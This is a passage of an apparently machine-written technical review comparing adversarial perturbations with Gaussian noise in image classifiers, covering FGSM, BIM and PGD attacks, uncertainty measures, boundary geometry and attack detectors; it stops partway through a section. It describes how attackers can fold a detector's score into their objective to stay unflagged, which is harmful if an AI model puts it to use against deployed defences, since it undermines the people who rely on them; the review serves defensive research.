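# How deep networks respond to adversarial perturbations and to random Gaussian noise, and what this means for detecting attacks

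## Adversarial perturbations, Gaussian noise and measures of uncertainty

A neural network that classifies images takes pixel values as input and returns a probability for each possible class. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to that input, computed to make the network return a wrong answer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that stays close to the original under some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. People often cannot see the change to the image. Random noise of the same size usually does not change the prediction.

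This contrast matters for defence because a network's output also gives some indication of how uncertain the prediction is. If uncertainty rose under attack but not under harmless noise, a simple rule could detect attacked inputs. Experimental results differ on whether this happens. In some experiments, uncertainty rises similarly under both; in others, it rises more under attack; and in others, the attacker can keep it low. Studies that seem to conflict may simply have used different definitions of uncertainty or of what makes two perturbations the same size.

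Most of these experiments use small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 input values. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 input values. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so a change of 8/255 on the rescaled range equals eight brightness levels on the original one.

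### The first measurements against noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep networks. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that made the network output a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They measured the size of the change with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and divided it by √n, where n is the number of pixels. This gives a typical change per pixel that can be compared directly with σ, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise.

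In one experiment, three small networks trained on MNIST misclassified 2.0 to 2.1% of untouched test digits. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, raised the attacked network's error to 100%. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06 raised error to between 2.2 and 2.6%. In a separate test, accuracy was still 51% under noise with σ = 1, which makes the digits hardly readable to a person.

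The 100% is true by construction, since the search aimed for an error on every image, while the noise figures are averages over random draws. These averages leave open whether a lucky draw could do as much damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests trying at least 10,000 draws of noise of the correct norm on each image and confirming that they succeed less often than the attack. Szegedy and colleagues also found that perturbations computed for one network caused only 5.9% error on a second network of the same design trained on the other half of the training images, where noise of about the same size caused 2.4%. Most of the damage to the first network therefore came from a direction fitted to that network.

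### Two ways to compute a perturbation

The attacks in most later experiments require less computation than that search. They use the loss, J(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct class y a low probability on input x. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to x to determine whether to increase or decrease each pixel value.

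Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM moves every input value by ε in a single step, so the L∞ norm of the perturbation, meaning the largest change to any one value, is also ε. The method is based on treating the network as roughly linear near x. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. Thousands of changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score. Zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on the same sum, and its contributions mostly cancel. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with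 an average confidence of 97.6% on those images, so a network can be confident in its errors under attack.

An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, BIM:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

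Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. The step size α was one brightness level, and the attack took ten steps at ε = 8. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with a thousand classes, FGSM at ε = 2 halved the accuracy of a standard classifier. The iterative version was more effective than FGSM when ε was below about 48, and its finer perturbations left the picture recognisable.

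Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM started from a random point within the perturbation limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that a gradient-based attacker will not find perturbations with much higher loss nearby. Carlini and colleagues treat BIM and PGD as nearly the same attack and advise against judging any defence on FGSM alone.

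### What "the same size" means

Gaussian noise shifts each of the n input values by an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The squared changes sum to about nσ², so the noise has an L2 length close to σ√n. This length varies little from draw to draw, because its standard deviation is about 0.7σ however large n is. An FGSM perturbation changes every value by exactly ε, provided no gradient entry is zero, so its L2 length is ε√n. Setting σ = ε therefore gives the noise about the same L2 length as the FGSM perturbation.

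A common choice of ε for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each image has 3,072 values, so the FGSM perturbation has length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 has a length of about 1.74 ± 0.02.

Gaussian noise that matches FGSM in the L2 norm does not also match it in the L∞ norm. A normal draw lands more than one standard deviation from zero about 32% of the time, so about 975 of the 3,072 values change by more than eight brightness levels. The largest change is typically around 3.7σ, or nearly 30 levels, which an L∞ limit of 8/255 would not allow. Shrinking the noise until its largest value meets the limit would reduce σ to roughly 2.2/255 and the L2 length to about 0.47, little more than a quarter of the attack's.

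Noise that randomly adds or subtracts exactly ε at every pixel is the same size as an FGSM perturbation and differs only in its signs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with this noise as a control, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Most of the later comparisons nevertheless use Gaussian noise.

Clipping can also change the length of a perturbation. Pixel values must stay between black and white, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, notes that FGSM implementations clip values to this range. Noisy images must be clipped too. At a pixel that is already black, clipping removes every downward change. MNIST images are mostly black, and over a fully black region clipping makes Gaussian noise about 29% shorter. How much an FGSM perturbation shrinks there depends on the direction of the gradient at each pixel.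 Two perturbations of equal length before clipping can therefore differ in length afterwards, so it is safer to measure both on the final images.

The length of an iterative attack's perturbation has to be measured, because many values change by less than the limit. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured the average lengths and scaled Gaussian noise to have the same mean L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, their FGSM perturbations had an average length of 2.74, compared with 0.48 for a version of BIM that stopped as soon as the network erred. Dividing by √3,072, where 3,072 is the number of values in each image, gives a noise σ of about 0.049 for FGSM and 0.009 for BIM. "Noise of equal size" is therefore almost six times as strong for FGSM as for this version of BIM, within a single study. Because only the means are matched, an individual image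 can also receive noise somewhat longer or shorter than its own adversarial perturbation.

### Measures of uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier produces a score, or logit, $z_c$ for each class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead in logits produces near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed an MNIST classifier images of pure Gaussian noise, and its average confidence was 91%. Yet a real digit received higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time, so softmax confidence can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is useless as a probability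 of being right.

Other measures need several plausible versions of the model. A Bayesian neural network supplies them by holding a probability distribution over its weights, given the training data. Each draw from this distribution is one version. Dropout approximates this with less computation. The experimenter runs the same input through the network T times at test time, switching off random parts of the network on each run. Feinman and colleagues used T = 50. The probability that version t gives to class c is $p_t(c)$, and the average over versions is $\bar p(c)$.

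Predictive entropy is the spread of the averaged probabilities:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\,\log_2 \bar p(c)$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equal, at 1 bit for two classes and 3.32 bits for ten. (Studies that use natural logarithms report the same quantity in nats; 1 bit is 0.693 nats.)

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual versions:

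$$I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H[p_t]$$

Mutual information is the part of the predictive entropy that comes from differences among the predictions of the model's versions. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why the distinction between the two measures matters for detection. A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy because every version gives both classes substantial probability, but low mutual information because the versions all give similar probabilities. A rule based on predictive entropy might therefore flag the image even though nobody has attacked it. Mutual information should be high only where the training data leave the weights poorly determined. Adversarial examples may lie in these regions, a hypothesis that several of the experiments in effect test.

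The variation ratio counts votes. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, define it as

$$V = 1 - \frac{f}{T}$$

where f is the number of versions that predict the most popular class. Dropout uncertainty, finally, is the variance of the predictions across the T runs, averaged over the C classes:

$$U = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(p_t(c) - \bar p(c)\big)^2$$

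An example with two versions of a model and two classes shows how the measures differ. If one version predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both versions predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but the mutual information is zero. The table also includes a case in which both versions are confident and agree.

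| Measure | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) twice | (0.99, 0.01) twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Variation ratio | 0.5 | depends on how ties break | 0 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Dropout uncertainty follows mutual information here because, as Smith and Gal show, the variance summed over classes is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the example, this sum is 0.32, while the exact mutual information is 0.37 nats.

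The last column could equally describe a successful attack in which both versions give the wrong class a probability of 0.99. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because it equals that entropy minus a non-negative term. Smith and Gal point out that attacks which raise the probability of a wrong class also lower the entropy as a side effect, and this lowers the upper limit on mutual information.

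### Detectors and the comparisons they need

A threshold detector computes a score for each input, such as its mutual information, and flags the input when the score exceeds a fixed threshold. *RAID* (2020), which presents one such detector, uses the standard definitions: the true positive rate is the share of attacked images flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the two rates against each other for every threshold, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a random attacked input scores above a random unattacked one.

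A detector that guesses at random has a ROC-AUC of 50%. A value well below 50% is still useful if the defender knows in advance that attacked inputs reliably score lower than clean ones. Flagging low scores instead of high ones then turns a ROC-AUC of 20% into 80%.

ROC-AUC does not reflect how rare attacks are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. For every 1,000 inputs, it will raise an average of about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags will be attacks.

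Evaluating a detector that may encounter noise requires three comparisons. Nearly every study compares attacked inputs with clean ones, which shows only that the score responds to the attack. Comparing noisy inputs with clean ones shows how often ordinary disturbances, such as those from a poor camera, would cause false alarms. Comparing attacked inputs with noisy ones, at matched perturbation magnitude, tests whether the score responds specifically to attacks or to any disturbance of that size. A score can do very well on the first comparison and no better than chance on the third. How much this matters depends on the application. Carlini and colleagues observe that some systems may refuse noisy inputs without harm, while others have to classify them correctly.

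*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers and compares how often it flags noisy and clean images. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector flagged 4.46% of images with random noise of size 8/255 and 17.51% at 32/255. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, it flagged 12.38% of images with the stronger noise. The test kept only noisy images whose predicted class had not changed. This probably makes the detector look more robust to noise than it is, because it leaves out the images that noise disturbed most.

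Some studies combine the two comparisons. Feinman and colleagues, for example, treat clean and noisy images as one unattacked group, which is a stricter test than using clean images alone but harder to interpret. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, the pooled ROC-AUC is the average of the ROC-AUCs against each. A pooled 80% could come from 80% against both, or from 98% against clean images and 62% against noisy ones.

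All of these figures also depend on what the attacker knows. The simplest attacker computes a perturbation against the classifier and ignores the detector. A defence-aware attacker knows the detector's score s and includes it in the objective, for example by choosing the perturbation δ to maximise

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, s(x+\delta)$$

within the same size limit, where λ sets how much weight to put on staying unflagged. Carlini and colleagues call success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and hold that an evaluation should assume full knowledge of how the defence works. They allow the defender to keep fresh random draws secret, which covers the random choices in dropout. Those draws give limited protection, because an attacker can average over many of them. Rawat and colleagues did so when they adapted FGSM to Bayesian networks, using the loss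 of the averaged prediction. Their attack takes the network's randomness into account but does nothing to keep the uncertainty low, so it counts as one that ignores the detector.

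## Why noise of equal size rarely changes the output

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation barely raised the error rate of the MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked. Most of the difference between the effects of noise and adversarial perturbations comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A classifier changes its prediction only when the input crosses a decision boundary, which separates inputs assigned to different classes. An attacker moves the input almost straight towards a nearby boundary, while random noise moves it almost entirely parallel to that boundary.

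### A flat boundary

The simplest case has two classes and a linear score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where x has d input values (the n of the earlier formulas). The model predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The weight vector w points along the normal, the direction perpendicular to that surface. The smallest adversarial perturbation, $r^*$, follows the normal until the score reaches zero:

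$$r^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \|r^*\| = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}$$

Now suppose the input moves in a random direction v of length 1 instead. Moving a distance t changes the score by t(w·v), so the input meets the boundary when

$$|t| = \frac{|f(x)|}{|w\cdot v|} = \frac{\|r^*\|}{|\cos\theta|}$$

where θ is the angle between v and the normal. To find a typical value of cos θ, choose d perpendicular axes, with the normal as the first. The squared components of v along these axes add up to 1, and a random direction favours no axis, so each squared component averages 1/d. Only about 1/√d of the length of v therefore lies along the normal. Random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction.

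The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Adding pixels makes Gaussian noise longer, with a total length of about σ√d, but its displacement along the normal to the boundary still has a standard deviation of σ. If the noise is only as long as $r^*$, this displacement has to be √d standard deviations from the mean for the input to cross the boundary. On CIFAR-10 that means 55 standard deviations, which will never happen in practice.

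Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d relation for linear classifiers. They also tested support vector machines (SVMs) trained to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. They scaled every image to length 1 and looked for the noise length at which 1% of random directions changed the prediction. For a linear SVM, this length averaged 0.97, about the length of the image itself, while the smallest adversarial perturbation they found averaged 0.08, a ratio of about 12. A flat boundary in 784 dimensions would give the same ratio, because 1% of normal draws land more than 2.33 standard deviations out on a given side, and √784/2.33 is about 12. The same reasoning can turn an error rate in noise into an estimate of the distance to the boundary. SVMs with curved boundaries, built from second- and third-degree polynomials, had ratios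 of about 11.3 and 10.5.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the √d scaling to Gaussian noise, up to constant factors. The result holds for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights and for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is roughly flat near the input.

### Searching a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) placed random noise and adversarial perturbations on a single scale. The attacker picks the shortest perturbation that changes the label, but only from the subspace spanned by m random directions. With m = 1 the attacker can choose only how far to move along one random line, and with m = d, the dimension of the input, the attacker is unrestricted. They call the cases in between semi-random noise.

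The linear derivation carries over with one change. Inside the subspace, the attacker's best direction is the projection of the normal onto it. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as keeping the first m coordinates of a random vector. The squares of those m coordinates add up to m/d on average, so the projection retains about √(m/d) of the normal's length, and the attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as $r^*$. For a linear classifier with L classes, the theorem states that the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace, $r^*_S$, satisfies

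$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\| \;\le\; \|r^*_S\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|$$

with probability greater than 1 − 2(L+1)q. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the chosen failure level q, but not on d.

If m = 0.01d, the factor √(d/m) is 10. On CIFAR-10, an attacker confined to about 31 random directions out of 3,072 would need a perturbation ten times the minimum, compared with roughly 55 times for a single random direction. The minimum is so small that a perturbation ten times larger may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues built a similarly constrained perturbation entirely from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". There were about 228 times as many input values as available directions, yet the perturbed photograph looked the same as the original and the network classified it as a pineapple.

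The theorem is tight for large m but loose for fully random noise (m = 1), the case that matters most here. At q = 0.05, the multipliers √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ are 0.90 and 1.13 for m = 250, but 0.31 and 33 for m = 1. For inputs with CIFAR-10's dimensions, the bounds at m = 1 therefore allow anything from 17 to about 1,800 times the smallest adversarial perturbation. The theorem guarantees this range with a probability of only 70% for two classes. For ten classes the stated probability is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

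Some of this width is unavoidable because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the calculated median factor is 82, with 5% of directions below 28 and 5% above roughly 880. This calculation allows the input to move either way along the line, but a single draw of noise that points away from a flat boundary never crosses it, whatever its length.

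### When the boundary curves

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the result needs an extra condition. At each point of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. They do this for both sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest ball found anywhere along the boundary. If every competing class k that is close enough to matter satisfies

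$$\kappa_k\,\|r^k\| \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

where $\|r^k\|$ is the distance to the boundary with that class, then the linear bounds still hold with slightly wider constants: the lower one shrinks by a factor of 0.875 and the upper one grows by 1.45. The guaranteed probability also falls somewhat.

The factor m/d in this condition comes from how much the boundary bends over the length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length √(d/m)‖r*‖ runs mostly parallel to the boundary, and a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about s²/(2R) over a sideways distance s. Taking s as the perturbation's length, R must be at least 5(d/m)‖r*‖ to keep the bend below a tenth of ‖r*‖, which is the stated condition when ζ₂ is close to 1. Noise is more effective when the boundary bends towards the input and less effective when it bends away.

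For m = 0.01d, the radius has to be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For m = 1 on CIFAR-10 dimensions, with q = 0.05, it has to be about 17 million times that distance, because ζ₂ is so large. Fawzi and colleagues did not show that real networks have radii this large. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three classifiers and found them close to flat except at corners where several classes meet, which the condition does not cover. Curvature estimates from one set of slices satisfied the condition for m of about 0.001d, though a slice can miss curvature in other directions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network may follow the √d rule without meeting it.

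The direct measurements are more convincing. Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 images for each network, drew a new random subspace of dimension m for each image, and compared the shortest successful perturbation in that subspace with the prediction √(d/m)‖r*‖. They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. The measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.01 times the prediction at m = d/4, and 1.04 to 1.10 times at m = d/100. At m = d/100, the spread across images was much wider for LeNet on MNIST (a standard deviation of 0.34) than for VGG-F (0.06), as expected, since m is only about 8 for LeNet and about 1,500 for VGG-F. These averages are evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat out to about ten times the minimum attack length. They do not cover m = 1, for which the paper offers a single example image.

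### Noise several times longer than the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested much larger noise on many more images. For three datasets they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two ready-made networks. For each image they could attack, they recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation they found. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length. In so many dimensions, almost all the draws lie near the surface of the ball, so they behave much like Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of attackable test images that at least one of the 2,000 draws pushed into a wrong class. For the first three datasets, this is the median over the class pairs.

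| Dataset | Noise up to 2× the attack | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | – | – | 1.4% |

With random noise twice the length of the attack, well over 99% of these images kept the same output across all 2,000 draws. Even one draw that changed the output would exclude an image from this count, so the count reflects rare changes that an average error rate could obscure.

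Sutton and colleagues also prove that for a flat boundary at distance ε, a single draw from a ball of radius ρ crosses with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

If the boundary is flat, a random draw on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 10ε has about a one in ten million chance of crossing it, so 2,000 draws should change the output for at most 0.02% of images. The measured share was 40.57%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has only 784 input values, the flat model overestimates the share. It predicts that at least one of the 2,000 draws will cross the boundary for nearly every image, but the measured share was 57%. Part of the discrepancy on CIFAR-10 may come from the attack, which need not find the shortest perturbation. If the true boundary lay at about 0.6 of the distance found, the flat model would give roughly 40%. Boundaries probably also bend towards some images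 and away from others, which a good average fit can hide. The flat model is therefore reliable for noise the same size as the adversarial perturbation, but not for the rare draws that change the output at ten times that size.

The gap between the effects of adversarial and random perturbations also exists only if inputs keep some distance from the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, so random noise changes the label with a non-vanishing probability. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training with large random perturbations greatly reduced accuracy and did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attack.

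### An illustration: entropy along an attack

The geometry also affects uncertainty, as an example with invented numbers shows. A two-class linear model gives the correct class a lead of 4 logits. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ shifts this lead with a standard deviation of 0.2. An adversarial perturbation of the same L2 length lies entirely along the normal to the decision boundary, so with CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions it shifts the lead by 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11.

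Noise hardly affects the entropy. The clean input has an entropy of 0.13 bits, and about 95% of noisy versions fall between 0.09 and 0.18 bits. The attack takes the entropy up and then down again:

| Share of the full attack | Lead of the correct class (logits) | Probability of the correct class | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.982 | 0.13 |
| 18% | 2 | 0.881 | 0.53 |
| 36% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
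| 54% | −2 | 0.119 | 0.53 |
| 72% | −4 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 100% | −7.1 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty therefore depends on how far past the boundary the attack stops. An attack designed to find the smallest successful change leaves the entropy near 1 bit, which any sensible threshold would flag. At 72% of the full length, the entropy is the same as on the clean image. At full length it is lower, so a detector that flags high entropy would rank the attacked image as safer than the original. With a threshold of 0.3 bits, the detector catches successful attacks that stop between 36% and about 62% of the way and misses those that go further.

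FGSM changes every pixel by the same magnitude instead of following the normal exactly. If the weights are normally distributed, an FGSM step of the same length shifts the lead by about 80% as much, or 8.8 logits, and the entropy ends near 0.07 bits, still below the clean value. The fair comparison also depends on the attack. Noise matched to the shortest successful attack would be only 36% as strong, and the resulting shifts in the lead would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 logits.

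The model in this example has only one set of weights, so there are no different versions to disagree and its mutual information is always zero. In a Bayesian network, mutual information far past the boundary depends on whether different versions of the model make the same errors, and geometry alone is not enough to determine this.

### Outputs under matched noise

The same contrast between adversarial perturbations and random noise appears in networks that predict quantities instead of classes, which have no decision boundary. In *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Li (2022) studied networks that imitate a slow physics simulation of a clamped plate bending under a load. The input is a 64 by 64 map of the plate's stiffness. One network predicts how far each part of the plate moves, and another predicts the stress. Zhang and Li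 reran the original simulation on every perturbed input to get the correct answer, so their error figures exclude any real change in how the plate behaves.

The attacks used FGSM and a variant that has the same L2 length but follows the gradient itself rather than its signs. The variant raised the mean squared error of the displacement network from 112 to 1,806, about sixteen times, and that of the stress network from 856 to 7,813, about nine times. Perturbations computed for a different network that had been trained to resist attack left the errors almost unchanged, so the damage depended on the direction of the change.

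Zhang and Li compared the attack with Gaussian noise of the same norm, applying 100 random perturbations to each of 50 test points. At the two larger of three perturbation sizes, the average log error under attack exceeded the largest log error among all 5,000 noisy inputs. At the smallest size, the two distributions overlapped substantially, though the attack still had the higher average. They also ran a Mann–Whitney test on all 1,000 test points, which ranks the errors from both groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The p-value was below 0.001 for both networks at all three sizes. After adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked inputs, the difference was no longer significant for stress at any size, but it was still significant for displacement at the two larger sizes.

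This result undermines a common way of estimating uncertainty, in which engineers perturb an input at random many times and use the spread of the outputs to measure how far off the answer could be. Zhang and Li's random samples almost never hit the directions in which the network fails, so the spread can be small even when a very close input produces a large error. However, they sampled around clean inputs, and the network may respond differently when noise is added to an input that has already been attacked.

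McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, studied models that predict brain responses to photographs. Each model feeds the features of a pretrained image network into a linear regression fitted to brain scans of four people. They searched for the perturbation, within an L2 limit, that changed the predicted response the most. As a control, they shuffled this perturbation, keeping its magnitude and statistical properties. In an example with a face image, the attack drove the predicted response of a face-selective brain region to the extreme end of its range, while the shuffled version had little or no effect. Randomised noise also had minimal effect across the models, but all the standard models were highly sensitive to the attack, even at the smallest size tested.

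Shuffling the values of an adversarial perturbation gives a better control than Gaussian noise in one respect, because it preserves both the L2 and the L∞ norm. But shuffling also destroys any spatial pattern, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of an adversarial direction from that of smooth or clustered noise in general.

### Changes inside the network

A detector could also look for differences in a network's inner layers. In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) compared how the layers of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, respond to adversarial perturbations and to Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. The attack they used tries to mislead the network and activate many of its neurons at once, and succeeded on 48% of 5,000 images. For each convolutional layer, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that contribute most to the prediction. They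 then measured the cosine similarity between the heatmaps of the clean and perturbed images. This similarity is 1 when the heatmaps have the same pattern.

Both attacks and noise changed the heatmaps, but attacks changed them more. The changes tended to be larger in deeper layers, and one layer near the end of the network was sensitive to both attacks and noise. A detector that only looks for unusual activity in a sensitive layer may therefore confuse the two. Tan and colleagues count a layer as compromised when its heatmap changes more than it does under the median noise sample, so by definition noise compromises a layer half the time. The reported rates for attacks range from about 40% to 80% depending on strength, and the lower end is no higher than the rate for noise. Heatmaps also changed more at a quarter of the original attack strength than at two or four times that strength.

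Tan and colleagues found the detector based on these changes unreliable and proposed a second one. It subtracts one type of heatmap from another to isolate activity unrelated to the pictured object, and flags the image if more than three clusters remain. In their examples, the resulting map was blank for Gaussian noise, and the method detected attacks more accurately than the first detector. However, their adversarial perturbations were clustered in the image, while the Gaussian noise was spread evenly, so the second detector might be responding to texture rather than to the attack. It would have been useful to test clustered but harmless noise as a third condition.

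*A Few Large Shifts* reports broader measurements, from four networks on each of three datasets. It measures how much the change between a clean image and its perturbed version grows from one layer to the next, by dividing the squared change at each layer, adjusted for the layer's size, by the same quantity at the layer before. Growth counts as abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations above the mean for random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. Abnormal growth occurred somewhere in the network for 3.57% of these harmless changes and 87.51% of attacks. The rate for attacks ranged from nearly 100% for PGD to about 76% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. In attacked images, one step between layers accounted for 70% of the total growth on average. On CIFAR-10 this was most often the final step,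 from the last hidden layer to the logits, where a change aligned with the weights has the large effect that the linear calculation predicts.

The low rate for harmless changes is partly a result of using the same three kinds of change to set the limit. The paper does not describe the noise as matched in size to the attacks. This matters less for a ratio than it usually would, because doubling a small perturbation roughly doubles the change at every layer and leaves the growth about the same. The greater obstacle for detection is that calculating the ratio requires the clean original, which a defender who receives only the attacked image does not have.

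## Predicting nearby adversarial examples from errors in noise

If a network's decision boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies of an image that it misclassifies determines how far the image is from the nearest adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to argue that adversarial examples and errors under random noise are two signs of the same phenomenon. On this account, a region of misclassified inputs lies close to the image. Random noise occasionally lands in that region, while an attack searches for its nearest point. If this is right, adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the network's error rate in noise, and they need no separate explanation.

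### From an error rate to a distance

The error set E contains every input that the model misclassifies. Ford and colleagues assume that the perturbations are too small to change the correct label. Suppose that E is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and that this boundary lies at distance d from a clean image. Only the part of the noise along the normal to the boundary matters, and it moves the image by σZ, where Z is a standard normal draw. The model therefore makes an error exactly when σZ is greater than d, and the error rate μ is

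$$\mu = P(\sigma Z > d) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. Solving for d gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The minus sign makes d positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.

If the error rate is 1% in noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The number of input values is not in the formula, but it affects the length of the noise. In three dimensions, typical noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 0.17, less than the distance to the error. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, its length is 5.54, about 24 times that distance. A network can thus classify 99% of heavily disturbed images correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to the original image.

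Lowering the error rate increases this distance only slowly. At an error rate of one in a million, d is 4.75σ, about twice its value at 1%. For noise with σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away.

### Tests on image networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula because neural networks do not have flat boundaries everywhere. For each test image, they found the σ at which noise caused errors 1% of the time, searched for the nearest error with PGD, and compared its distance with the predicted 2.33σ. The CIFAR-10 networks included one with ordinary training, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one trained on adversarial examples. On ImageNet, they used Inception v3, trained with and without noise.

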